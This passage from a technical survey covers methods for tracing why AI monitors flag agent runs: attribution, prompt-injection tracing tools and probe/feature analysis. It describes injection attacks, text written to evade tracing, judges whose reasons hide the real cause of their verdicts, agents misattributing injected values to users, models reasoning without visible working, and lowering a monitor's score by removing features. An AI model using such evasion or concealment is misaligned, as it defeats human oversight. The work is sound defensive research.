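Another test, which requires no edits, is to run the method repeatedly and compare the results. Methods that sample, such as SHAP, can give different answers each time, and a pointer that points to step 9 in only four of ten runs is a poor guide for a reviewer. But stability alone is weak evidence of faithfulness, since the centre dummy is perfectly stable.

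The monitor has to stay the same during these repeats. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when variables are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (meaning that it orders every pair of variables). Two equally accurate models may rely on different variables in a correlated pair, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must change from one to the other. A pointer that changes after an operator retrains the monitor may therefore still be faithful.

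### What good axioms don't guarantee

These tests are necessary even for a method with attractive mathematical properties. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that someone who uses a complete and linear method, such as SHAP or integrated gradients, to infer how a model behaves near a given case may do no better than random guessing. "Complete" has a different meaning here, the same as efficiency in the Shapley axioms, and "linear" corresponds to additivity.

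An example with one variable shows why. Suppose a monitor's score depends only on how many files an agent uploads, and averages 20 over normal runs. An agent uploads three files and scores 80. Any complete method must attribute the full difference of 60 to the file count. But one monitor that fits this description might give a score of 50 for two files, and another might give 95. The method returns 60 for both, so the 60 doesn't show whether uploading one file fewer would have lowered the score. If the method is also linear, the same problem arises for monitors that add up several such variables.

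The theorem has two main assumptions. The model must come from a family flexible enough to change direction sharply near the case, a condition neural networks easily meet. The reference data must also not lie entirely in the neighbourhood of the case, because the reference value would then carry information about nearby behaviour. The theorem shows that these methods can fail but doesn't establish how often. In the accompanying experiments on trained models, they often performed close to random guessing.

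The theorem covers small changes near a case, not the removal of a variable. With only one variable, the share of 60 matches the drop from 80 to the normal average. When variables interact, a variable's share may not match the drop from removing it. For example, resetting the number of changed files would have removed 21.05 points, but the Shapley rule gave it only 12.5.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly to find out. For example, to learn whether one file fewer would have helped, one changes the number of files from three to two and checks the score. They found that this approach, which is close to a removal test, can outperform much more complicated methods.

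Arora and colleagues respond that their method escapes the theorem because it learns only an order of importance, with no shares that must add up. It trains that order directly on the user's chosen goal. On the benchmark mentioned above, it scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives up completeness as too restrictive but keeps linearity. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for much simpler functions with one group of correlated variables, and proposes assigning credit to groups instead of single variables. All three change the method, and none shows that SHAP or integrated gradients is safe to use without a test.

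### Does the monitor's written reason explain its score?

The easiest pointer to produce is a language-model monitor's own written explanation. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) describes a system that has language models check an output in several ways. The system explains a low score by returning the written explanation from the check that gave the lowest rating.

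A written reason can go through the same tests as any other pointer. Suppose the monitor gives a run 87 and cites step 9. Deleting step 9 gives 84, and deleting a random step gives 85. The cited step accounts for 3 points and a random one for 2, and the alert still fires without the cited step, so the citation doesn't explain the score. (A keep-only test should follow, in case another passage repeats the same evidence.)

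Differences this small may also be noise. *PreAct-Bench* prompts the monitor for precise scores instead of round numbers, but that doesn't make the last digit reliable. If repeated scores for the same record have a standard deviation of 3, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of about 4. The monitor should therefore score each version several times.

Published tests of this kind on safety monitors are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from studies of language models used as judges, which grade answers or choose the better of two. Even that work is recent. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) noted that the studies of judges it discussed had not examined whether the judges' explanations were faithful.

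Several later studies use planted causes. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, attached false labels to pairs of answers, for example dating one to 2025 and the other to 1950. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 percent of the time when that answer had the newer date and 42 percent when the dates were swapped. Neither GPT-4o nor Gemini 2.5 Flash ever mentioned a label in its reasons, which cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

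*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges. In creative writing, swapping the dates shifted the judges' choices by 9 to 71 percentage points, and no judge mentioned the dates in more than 5 percent of its reasons. On factual questions, two judges mentioned the dates about half the time, yet their choices still shifted by more than 30 points. These are older models, and the prompt asked for only a brief reason, so current monitors may do better. But a reviewer who relied on those reasons would usually have missed that the dates were changing the verdicts.

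Removal tests give mixed results. *MM-SCALE* (2026) tested models that make moral judgments from an image and a text. When a model's reasons drew on both, removing one changed the rating by at least a point in 64 to 79 percent of cases. When the reasons seemed to rest on the image, removing the image often changed nothing. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers edited answers to reverse the correct verdict on a criterion, but the judge's verdict reversed in only 37.7 percent of 493 pairs. Some of the edits or criteria may have been faulty, but the gap is large. Writing the evidence down doesn't ensure that a judge uses it either. The judges in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) often listed the evidence against a claim and then ruled as if it were not there.

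Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, changed the labels on pairs of equivalent summaries. They report that even when the verdict stayed the same, the explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures are hard to accept because, by the paper's formula, the numerical representations of the two explanations would have to point in broadly opposite directions, which is odd for two texts about the same summaries.

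Their proposed remedy is more useful. The judge first writes notes with quotations, then must score from those notes without changing them. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, this judge's explanations changed by 0.08 to 0.11, and an ordinary judge's by 0.14 to 0.18. They tested only five small models on summaries and reported no confidence intervals. On AutoMonitor-Bench, asking monitors to quote evidence increased false alarms on safety violations, so the remedy may have the same drawback.

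Having a second model read the explanation is a poor substitute for a test. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three language models rated explanations of why a request had been denied. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84 to 89 percent of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings barely separated faithful explanations from unfaithful ones (AUROC 0.54 to 0.56). One of the models reached an AUROC of 0.97 on a more concrete question, whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request allowed. But only an exact check could show which model could be trusted with that question.

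### MoME and monitors that disagree

Yang, Wu and colleagues built a monitor meant to give evidence for its verdicts. In their method, MoME, the monitor writes a report with a category, a severity, exact quotations, a rationale and a confidence score. To get training data, they had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano write 22,448 reports on a small reasoning model's work, and kept only those whose quotations matched the original text exactly. This guards against invented evidence, but a genuine quotation can still be irrelevant to the verdict. They did not test whether deleting the quoted passages changed the verdict, so it is unknown whether MoME's evidence is faithful.

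The trained monitor got the best results on six of eight types of planted cue, but the measure used is flawed. It multiplies the monitor's overall flagging rate by the share of runs in which the cue did or didn't sway the model, without taking into account which runs the monitor flagged. If the cue swayed 20 percent of runs, a monitor that flagged exactly those runs would score 0.84, while one that flagged none would score 0.89. Some of the improvement may therefore come from flagging fewer runs.

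The two monitors that supplied the training data made opposite kinds of error. GPT-4o-mini raised the most false alarms, and GPT-5-nano missed the most misbehaviour. The researchers could assemble 7,352 pairs of reports with identical prompts, where one verdict was right and the other wrong.

Because monitors disagree this much, one monitor's reasons are weak evidence about another's score, so a faithfulness test has to use the monitor that raised the alert. This matters for layered systems like OpenAI's, where a model-based reviewer follows a probe. The reviewer describes the run from its own reading, so even an accurate description may miss what the probe reacted to.

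## Which passage of the input was responsible?

A passage can cause an alert either by raising the monitor's score directly or by leading the watched model to do something that the monitor then flags, as the planted instruction did in the 12-step run.

Most tracing methods edit the text and measure how a number changes, so they can be used to explain either the alert or the model's behaviour. The number is the monitor's score when explaining the alert, and the probability the model assigns to its original output when explaining the behaviour. Computing this probability doesn't require any new output. The model processes the edited text followed by the original output, and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the output's tokens gives the probability of the whole output. Nearly all the published experiments measure the model's behaviour, so they mostly concern the event behind an alert.

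*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes text that caused a statement from text that supports it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, a reviewer looking for supporting text would find nothing, because the input doesn't support the statement. Looking for what caused the statement should lead the reviewer to the misread sentence.

### Two identical passages

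The simplest method applies the removal test to one passage at a time. Another applies the keep-only test, scoring each passage alone. The two can disagree completely when an input contains duplicates. Suppose someone plants the same passage twice, and a monitor scores the input 0.9 if either copy is present and 0.1 if neither is.

Removing one copy leaves the other, so the score stays at 0.9 and each copy gets a credit of 0. A reviewer would conclude that neither copy mattered and search elsewhere, even though the two copies are the whole cause.

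Scoring each copy alone gives each a credit of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The reviewer would correctly conclude that one copy is enough to raise the alert, but might then delete one and expect the score to drop to 0.1. The two credits also add up to 1.6, though there is only 0.8 to explain.

With the Shapley value, whichever copy comes first adds 0.8 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 0.4. The reviewer would see two equal contributors whose credits add up to the correct total. But deleting one copy doesn't change the score and deleting both lowers it by 0.8, so neither edit has an effect of 0.4. Whichever method the reviewer uses, they should remove together all the passages it identifies and rescore the input.

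Each copy gets less Shapley credit as the number of copies grows. Five copies would get 0.16 each, which is more than the 0 that irrelevant passages get but below a fixed cutoff such as 0.2.

Like the keep-only test, scoring each passage on its own handles combinations of passages poorly. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that concludes Alice is taller than Charlie from one passage comparing Alice with Bob and another comparing Bob with Charlie. Scored separately, both passages may get little credit.

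### Random subsets and groups of passages

ContextCite removes many passages at once. It splits the input into sentences and draws random subsets, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half. For each subset, it measures the probability of the original output and converts it to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the log-odds based on which sentences were present, and uses each sentence's weight as its credit. A penalty in the fit sets most weights to zero.

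The penalty saves computation because usually only a few sentences matter to a given statement. In one example with a 98-sentence input, 32 subsets were enough, whereas removing each sentence in turn would have required 98. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in the input, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95 percent of the time.

Duplicates weaken this method too. Without the log-odds and the penalty, two copies in the example get a weight of 0.4 each, the same as their Shapley values. With five copies, each makes a difference only when the other four are absent, which happens in 1 in 16 subsets. Its weight falls to 0.05, and the noise in a small sample can easily hide an effect that small.

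TracLLM narrows the search by scoring groups of passages. To find the five most responsible passages among 200, it first divides the input into eight groups of 25. It estimates a Shapley value for each group, keeps the five groups with the highest values, splits each in half and repeats. After about six rounds, five single passages remain, and no round scores more than ten groups.

TracLLM also averages only the largest fifth of the amounts a group adds across the sampled orders, whereas the usual Shapley estimate averages all of them. With five identical copies, each comes before the other four in a fifth of all orders, so its credit would be about 0.8 instead of 0.16. The credits no longer add up to the total, but they separate the responsible passages from the rest more clearly. The method then repeats the search with one-at-a-time removal and with each group scored alone, and gives each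 passage the highest credit from the three searches.

Wang and colleagues prove that the search with exact Shapley values finds every responsible passage in two idealized cases, where the output needs all of the passages or any one of them is enough. The proof assumes that the method is allowed to name at least as many passages as are responsible, but an investigator can't know that number beforehand. The investigator can remove the named passages, check whether the output changes, and search again if it doesn't. With ten planted instructions in each document, this took 2.11 searches on average.

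### Reading attention weights

For each token it processes, a language model computes attention weights that determine how much information it takes from each earlier token. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method of the same name that estimates a passage's credit from the output tokens' attention weights on that passage, averaged over all parts of the model.

Averaging attention over the whole passage works poorly because most of it goes to a few tokens, such as full stops, where the model seems to gather information about the sentence. AttnTrace therefore averages over only the five tokens in each passage that receive the most attention.

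Duplicate passages are a problem here too. The weights that a token gives to all earlier tokens add up to 1, so passages that push towards the same output share the attention. To reduce this effect, AttnTrace computes the credits on a random 40 percent of the passages, repeats this 30 times with new samples and averages the results. When one of two copies is in the sample, the other is absent about 60 percent of the time, and the copy that is present then gets the attention that both would have shared.

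Attention weights are a quick way to choose which passages to test by removal, but a high weight doesn't prove that a passage changed the output.

### How often the methods find planted text

The fullest comparison comes from the AttnTrace experiments, which reuse the TracLLM setup. For one test, the researchers took 100 documents, averaging about 11,000 words, from the question-answering dataset MuSiQue. They picked five random places in each document, inserted an instruction to give a certain wrong answer, and split the document into 100-word passages. For another test, they used questions from HotpotQA. They planted five false passages per question in the database, then gave the model 50 retrieved passages. Each method had to name five passages responsible for the wrong answer given by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

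| Method | Planted instructions: precision | Recall | Seconds | False documents: precision and recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one at a time | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 | 0.27 | 27 |
| Scoring each alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 | 0.77 | 2 |
| Shapley value, sampled | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 | 0.75 | 146 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 | 0.74 | 170 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 | 0.80 | 135 |
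| Plain average of attention | 0.77 | 0.63 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 22 | 0.95 | 8 |

Precision is the share of named passages that contained planted text, and recall is the share of passages with planted text that the method named. Recall in the first test can't reach 1 because some instructions crossed passage boundaries, so there were more than five passages to find.

Removing one passage at a time did badly because, as in the worked example, four other copies remained after each removal. It would probably do much better with a single planted passage. Having five copies also suits scoring each passage alone, which matched TracLLM on the planted instructions in about a hundredth of the time. But when the TracLLM researchers planted two texts that worked only in combination, scoring each passage alone found 14 percent of the planted passages, while TracLLM found 95 percent.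 An investigator who doesn't know how many passages were involved therefore can't rely on scoring each one alone, though it is sensible to try that first.

AttnTrace and TracLLM both had a recall of 0.98 on the two-part attack, but AttnTrace took 21 seconds, compared with 389 for TracLLM. AttnTrace is more accurate mainly at finding false documents. On the three datasets with planted instructions, its precision was at most 0.05 higher than TracLLM's.

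Removing the passages that AttnTrace named confirms that they mattered. In a version with three planted instructions per document, Llama gave the attacker's answer 77 percent of the time before the five named passages were removed and 1 percent of the time after. The method also worked on GPT-5. Outsiders can't see GPT-5's attention weights, so Wang and colleagues traced its answers using Llama's attention weights instead. Removing the named passages lowered the attack's success rate from 60 percent to zero.

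### Looking for the planted text itself

*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts with text already known or suspected to be contaminated and looks for the part that reads like an inserted instruction. It doesn't measure influence on the output.

PromptLocate first splits the text into segments, dividing it wherever two neighbouring words differ enough in meaning, as measured by the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent them. It then uses a detector, which is a language model told to repeat a secret string and ignore whatever text follows. If the string is missing from the reply, the text probably contained an instruction that diverted the model. PromptLocate searches for the shortest opening stretch of the text that sets off the detector, halving the range at each check to keep the number of checks small. If the first eight segments set it off and the first seven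 don't, PromptLocate marks segment 8, removes it and starts again.

An attacker may also plant material for the instruction to work on, such as a sentence to repeat. The detector tends to miss this material, so the last step examines the text after each marked instruction. If removing a stretch of that text makes what follows more predictable, the stretch probably didn't belong there.

Across seven types of attack, the text PromptLocate identified matched the planted text with scores of 0.94 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best attribution method for each attack scored 0.48 to 0.78. On tool results from AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, PromptLocate scored 0.81 to 0.96. It took about 11 seconds per sample on a modest graphics card.

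PromptLocate made up for a weak detector by checking progressively longer stretches of text. In a test on product reviews, each product had seven genuine reviews and three that together contained a planted prompt. Jia and colleagues report that PromptLocate wrongly flagged at most 1 percent of the genuine reviews and missed at most 4 percent of the planted ones. When the same detector checked each review separately, it wrongly flagged 44 to 68 percent of the genuine reviews and missed 32 to 64 percent of the planted ones.

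The results reverse on long inputs. AttnTrace reports that about 93 percent of the tokens PromptLocate named in the MuSiQue documents were clean. The paper suggests that the cause is PromptLocate's detector, which was not trained on long texts. PromptLocate also can't find a false document that contains no instruction. Because it doesn't use the output, it may name a planted instruction that had no effect, so investigators need to run a removal test before treating that instruction as the cause.

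### Tracing first and detecting afterwards

An investigator normally detects an attack and then traces it, but for long inputs, tracing first can work better. In the AttnTrace experiments, an off-the-shelf version of the secret-string detector flagged every clean MuSiQue document. The researchers had AttnTrace pick the three passages that most influenced the answer and gave only those to the detector. Its false alarm rate fell from 100 to 6 percent, and it missed between 0 and 21 percent of attacks, depending on the type. A second detector, which checks whether the model's attention has been drawn away from the user's task, also improved. On the simplest attack, its miss rate fell from 64 to 21 percent and its false alarm rate from 13 to 6 percent.

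The gain makes sense because the detector judges 300 words instead of 11,000. But tracing requires an output, so the check can only start after the model has answered. For an agent, that still leaves time to stop a proposed action before it runs.

The same researchers applied AttnTrace to scientific papers. The newspaper Nikkei had found papers from 14 universities with hidden instructions, in white or tiny type, telling AI reviewers to be positive. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini review one such paper of 18,350 words, and it strongly recommended acceptance. AttnTrace took 36 seconds to rank the paper's passages and put the hidden instruction first. This is a single case, and it doesn't include a second review with the instruction deleted. GPT-4o-mini might have recommended the paper anyway, in which case an editor would have found misconduct but not the reason for the recommendation.

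In *AgentWatcher*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for agents that does tracing before detection. When the agent proposes an action, the monitor finds the few stretches of earlier text that receive the most attention, and a second model checks only those against written rules about what counts as a planted instruction. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 22 percent of the time without a defence and at most 1 percent with the monitor, while the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 73 to 71 percent. On long government reports, the monitor cut the success rate of direct attacks from 86 to 6 percent. The best competing detector that didn't reduce usefulness cut it to 23 percent. Some of this advantage may come from the checking model's extra training on 20,000 examples rather than from the tracing.

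The text named in an alert may not have caused the agent's action. In one example, an agent made a harmless request for the date, and the checking model raised an alert because the input contained an instruction to transfer money. Stopping the agent was sensible, but the instruction had not caused the request for the date.

### Text written to avoid being found

An attacker who knows about tracing may write text that influences the model without standing out. The AttnTrace paper tested this with planted text optimized both to produce the wrong answer and to attract little attention. The attack still worked on the model, but AttnTrace identified the text in every successful case. Splitting an instruction into four scattered pieces evaded tracing better. Recall was between 0.77 and 0.87 when AttnTrace returned five passages and between 0.88 and 0.98 when it returned ten, but returning ten gives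 a reviewer more clean passages to read.

PromptLocate's match with the planted text stayed between 0.86 and 0.96 under eight attacks designed against its individual steps. But those tests assume that the contamination has already been detected, and PromptLocate never receives text that the initial detector misses.

Asking a model to cite the passages behind its answer is much easier to defeat. In the TracLLM experiments, GPT-4o's citations of false documents had a precision of 0.88 on one dataset, but this fell to 0.50 when the documents also contained text meant to influence what it cited.

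In each of these cases except the citations, the people who built the method also designed the attack on it. An outside attacker with more time might do better. TracLLM, AttnTrace, AgentWatcher and PromptLocate also share an author, Jinyuan Jia, so independent comparisons would be useful.

### When the text entered many steps earlier

An agent may read a planted instruction at step 3 and act on it at step 9, with other tool results in between. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, trace such actions by one-at-a-time removal, but only when the agent is about to do something risky, such as sending a message or writing a file. For the user's request and for each earlier tool result, they calculate

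influence of *X* = [log *P*(action | everything) − log *P*(action | everything except *X*)] / number of tokens in the action

If a tool result has more influence than the user's request, the system cleans that result and has the agent choose again. A smaller model does the scoring and can process all the edited versions in one batch.

Because the method compares tool results with the user's request, it can report that none of them was responsible, which most ranking methods can't do. In ordinary runs, the request usually has the most influence on a risky action, so no tool result stands out. There will be exceptions, such as when a user tells an agent to do whatever an email asks. The cleaning step therefore considers the request when deciding what to remove.

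Deleting the planted text may not be enough by the time the agent acts, because the agent has often repeated the instruction in its own reasoning at steps 4 to 8, and that reasoning can lead it to the same action again. Kim and colleagues therefore also blank out the agent's reasoning from the first suspect result onwards. The repeated instruction acts as a second copy of the planted text, so it could also make the original look less influential than it was.

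*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu et al., 2026) handles literal copies by merging near-identical chunks of text before removing them. In the example with two copies, this would turn credits of 0 and 0 into a single credit of 0.8. The system also has the agent predict at each step which tools it is likely to use next. If the agent then proposes a different tool, the system hides related chunks of earlier tool results one by one, looking for a chunk whose removal makes the proposed tool less likely relative to the expected one. In the 12-step run, hiding the planted instruction should make "upload" less likely and "run the tests" more likely.

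An attack can also leave the tool unchanged and alter only its inputs, for example by replacing the address on an email the user asked for. ActGuard therefore searches earlier tool results for the address itself. In one group of tests, attacks succeeded 3 percent of the time with this search and 24.5 percent without it.

Across 560 attack cases in AgentDyn, a benchmark with long tasks and legitimate instructions from third parties, ActGuard reduced the attack success rate from 51 to 2 percent. The agent also completed more of the users' tasks under attack, 47.5 percent instead of 35. The average time per task rose from 54 to 106 seconds. Repeating the planted text many times didn't help the attacker's instruction succeed, but it used up the agent's allowed attempts, so the agent finished fewer tasks.

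Asking the agent where an address came from would take less work, but the answer may be wrong. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) warns in its reviewing prompt that agents sometimes follow an instruction they have read and then attribute the value to the user. A reviewer can check such a claim by searching the user's request for the address.

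## Which internal feature of the model was responsible?

The text alone may not explain a probe's alerts, because the probe reads the model's activations. The same command to upload a file can score high in one run and low in another, depending on what the model has inferred about the surrounding steps, so explaining the score requires examining the activations.

Written reasoning is also becoming less useful as a source of explanations. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The institute tested how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing down any working. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes.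 Earlier models had only solved problems that would take up to about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of these properties are weakening faster than they anticipated.

The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models better at predicting text also reason better without written steps. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. If an agent forms its plan without writing it down, there may be no passage of reasoning to point to.

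### Splitting a probe's score over tokens

A linear probe has one weight for each dimension of the activations. Its score for a single token is *θ* · *a*, where *a* is the token's activations and *θ* the list of weights. A run has many tokens, so the probe needs a rule for combining them. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested several rules, including these three, written here for a text of *T* tokens:

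- Mean pooling: *s* = (1/*T*) Σ *θ* · *aₜ*
- Last token: *s* = *θ* · *a* at token *T*
- Attention: *s* = Σ *wₜ* (*θᵥ* · *aₜ*), where *wₜ* = exp(*θ_q* · *aₜ*) / Σ exp(*θ_q* · *aᵤ*), with the last sum over all tokens *u*

An attention probe learns two lists of weights. One scores each token, and the other determines how much that token counts.

Mean pooling and attention both compute the score as a weighted sum of token scores, so each token has an exact share of it. Suppose four tokens have individual scores of 10, 2, 2 and 2. Mean pooling gives 4, and the first token contributes 2.5 of that. An attention probe that weights the tokens 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 gives 7.6, and the first token contributes 7.

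But these shares don't predict what happens when a token is deleted. Without the first token, both probes give 2, so the score drops by 2 under mean pooling and by 5.6 under attention. Deleting one of the other tokens raises the mean-pooled score from 4 to 4.67, even though that token contributed 0.5. These figures hold only if the remaining activations stay the same, but in a real model, deleting a token can change the activations of every token after it.

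With a last-token probe, the whole score belongs to the last token, which may be only a full stop. The useful information came from earlier text, and splitting the score by token doesn't show where.

The other two probes have a milder form of the same problem, because attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the 12-step run, the planted instruction entered at step 3, but a probe for planted instructions might give its highest score at step 9, when the agent acts on what it read. Splitting the score over tokens shows where the probe detected the information. To find where the information entered the run, one can edit the input and recompute the score, as in the tests on passages.

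### Splitting it over features

Single dimensions of an activation rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder therefore rewrites the activation as a combination of features, which are directions that tend to stand for one concept each:

*h* = *b* + Σ *zᵢdᵢ* + *e*

Here *h* is the activation, *b* is a constant, *dᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*, and *zᵢ* is how active that feature is. The reconstruction error, *e*, is the part of the activation that the features do not capture. One autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 16,384 features, of which about 41 are active on an average token. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

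A transcoder also has sparse features, but it imitates an MLP block instead of rewriting an activation. The MLP block is the part of each layer that transforms each token's activations separately. Imitating it lets researchers trace how features in one layer activate features in later ones.

Since a linear probe's score is a weighted sum, it splits in the same way as the activation:

*θ* · *h* = *θ* · *b* + Σ *zᵢ* (*θ* · *dᵢ*) + *θ* · *e*

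In an invented example, a probe for data theft has a threshold of 4, the constant is zero, and three features are active:

| Source | Activity | Weight given by the probe | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands that send files | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| File names | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Routine testing | 2 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Reconstruction error | | | 0.8 |
| Total | | | 4.4 |

The feature for file names is the most active, but it contributes much less to the score than the feature for sending files. Removing the feature for sending files would lower the score by exactly 3.6, because nothing lies between the features and the probe. But the named features add up to only 3.6, which is below the threshold, so the alert wouldn't have fired without the 0.8 that no feature explains.

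Reconstruction error can be large. The four autoencoders in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) left between 4.5 and 27.5 percent of the variation in activations unexplained. Those figures are averages over all directions, so the error could matter more or less for a particular probe. An explanation of an alert should report *θ* · *e*, the error's contribution to the probe's score, next to the named features.

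Tyagi and Heimersheim also tested probes that avoid this remainder by taking the features directly as input. They picked the 1,024 features whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples and trained a linear probe on those. The score is then an exact sum over features and, with mean pooling, over tokens too. But the monitor can't detect anything the autoencoder failed to capture.

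### Tracing the score back through the layers

The sum over features doesn't show what activated them. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces a probe's score back to features in earlier layers. Its method, Concept-Targeted Attribution, builds an attribution graph, a network in which each arrow estimates how much one feature contributed to another.

Researchers normally root such a graph at the next word, so it shows why the model was about to write that word. Palit and colleagues give the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic remark and continues with "The platform", after which the model may predict "removed". A graph rooted at "removed" explains that choice of word but not how the model recognized the remark as toxic. Concept-Targeted Attribution instead roots the graph at the score of a toxicity probe.

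The method first trains a probe at every layer. The probe's direction is the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones. There are 5,000 examples of each kind, a fifth of which are set aside for validation. The method then picks the layer where the score of positive examples rises most steeply, as long as the probe's accuracy there is close to its best. It doesn't choose by accuracy alone, because the most accurate layer might only be carrying information that an earlier layer computed.

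Next, a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLP blocks. Its features can contribute directly to any later layer, so the graph doesn't have to repeat a feature at each one. For the prompt in question, the method freezes the attention weights and the other nonlinear parts at the values they took. This makes the remaining computation linear, so the influence of one feature on another is the product of the first feature's output direction, the frozen connections between them and the second feature's input direction. Finally, the method prunes the graph to the features that account for 80 percent of the total effect. Because attention is frozen, the graph will miss a feature that mattered by changing which tokens the model attended to.

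To test the graphs, Palit and colleagues built two for each prompt, one rooted at the probe score and one at the next word, using 50 prompts per concept. They then removed the features found only in the probe graph, only in the output graph, or in both. These are the results on Gemma-2-2B:

| Concept | Original score | Probe-only features removed: score | Next word changed | Output-only features removed: score | Next word changed | Shared features removed: score | Next word changed |
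|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 | 0% | 101.8 | 100% | 36.5 | 38% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 | 0% | 28.7 | 100% | 0.6 | 30% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 | 0% | −20.9 | 92% | −11.2 | 17% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 | 25% | 41.8 | 100% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, the features that raised the monitor's score were largely separate from those that determined the next word. Removing the probe-only features cut the score by more than half without changing any words, while removing the output-only features changed every word but left the score almost the same. Palit and colleagues suggest that one could use this separation to suppress a harmful concept inside a model without disrupting its general behaviour. For an operator, that could mean a lower monitor score with the same output.

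The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Removing the probe-only features lowered the score by only 12 points and changed the next word a quarter of the time. Most of the score depended on features that the two graphs shared. The reasoning result is hard to interpret because the probe's score was negative on every test prompt, so removing features raised the score towards zero.

The experiment didn't include a comparison with random features, though the two removals partly serve as controls for each other. Removing about 347 output-only features barely changed the toxicity score, so the large drop from removing about 190 probe-only features wasn't just a side effect of removing many features.

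However, some of the separation may be automatic, because an output graph can include features in layers after layer 22, which a probe at that layer can't respond to. Results on a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, suggest that the output graphs did include such later features. Its truthfulness probe reads layer 1, and the probe graph had about 23 features, while the output graph had about 370. A fairer test would compare only features at or before the probe's layer.

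In the Llama results, removing the probe-only features moved the sentiment score from −0.47 to 2.40. The score changed sign and its magnitude grew about fivefold, although Palit and colleagues describe the change as a reduction in magnitude. The features clearly affected the score, but removing them did more than cancel their contribution.

The tests also checked only the next word. An agent's plan might change several sentences later, so an unchanged next word is weak evidence that its behaviour would stay the same.

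### Features that correlate with an outcome

A much easier way to look for a responsible feature is to find one whose activity rises and falls with the outcome of interest. Guo and colleagues tested how well this correlation predicts the effect of removing the feature. Each of their probes used a single feature's direction to predict how likely a model was to give a particular answer in tasks such as naming a country's capital or adding two numbers, so the probes weren't safety monitors.

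For each feature, they compared the change that the probe implied with an estimate of the effect of setting the feature to zero. The estimate came from the model's gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to small changes in the activations. Gradients can mislead about large changes, so they also removed features one at a time. When removal had an effect, the gradient predicted its direction in 91 to 97 percent of cases, and the probe did so in 17 to 35 percent. (A prediction of no change counted as wrong.)

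Across four models, they examined 756 pairings of a feature with a task. By the gradient estimate, the outcomes were:

- In 217 pairings, the probe implied a change in the right direction. It overstated the size by a median factor of about 7.5 to 11, depending on the model.
- In 114, it implied a change in the wrong direction.
- In 217, it implied little or no change although removing the feature had an effect.
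- In the remaining 208, removing the feature had a negligible effect.

The factor of 7.5 to 11 applies to fewer than a third of the pairings. In many of the others, the probe got more than the size wrong.

The biggest source of error is that a probe can attribute one feature's effect to another. If two features always have the same activity but only the second affects the output, a probe that reads the first will show a perfect relationship with the output, even though removing the first would do nothing. The same error occurs across tokens, because these probes read only the last token, while removal affected the feature at nearly every token. Of the 217 missed effects, 213 involved features that were never active at the last token.

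A second source of error is that the slope a probe fits across many prompts can differ from the model's sensitivity on any one of them. For example, the probability of an answer might differ greatly between two groups of prompts but hardly respond to small changes within either group. A third, smaller source is that removing a feature makes a larger change on prompts where the feature is more active, and the model may be more or less sensitive on those prompts.

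In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A method based on observed activity ranked one feature first, but removing that feature barely changed the probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

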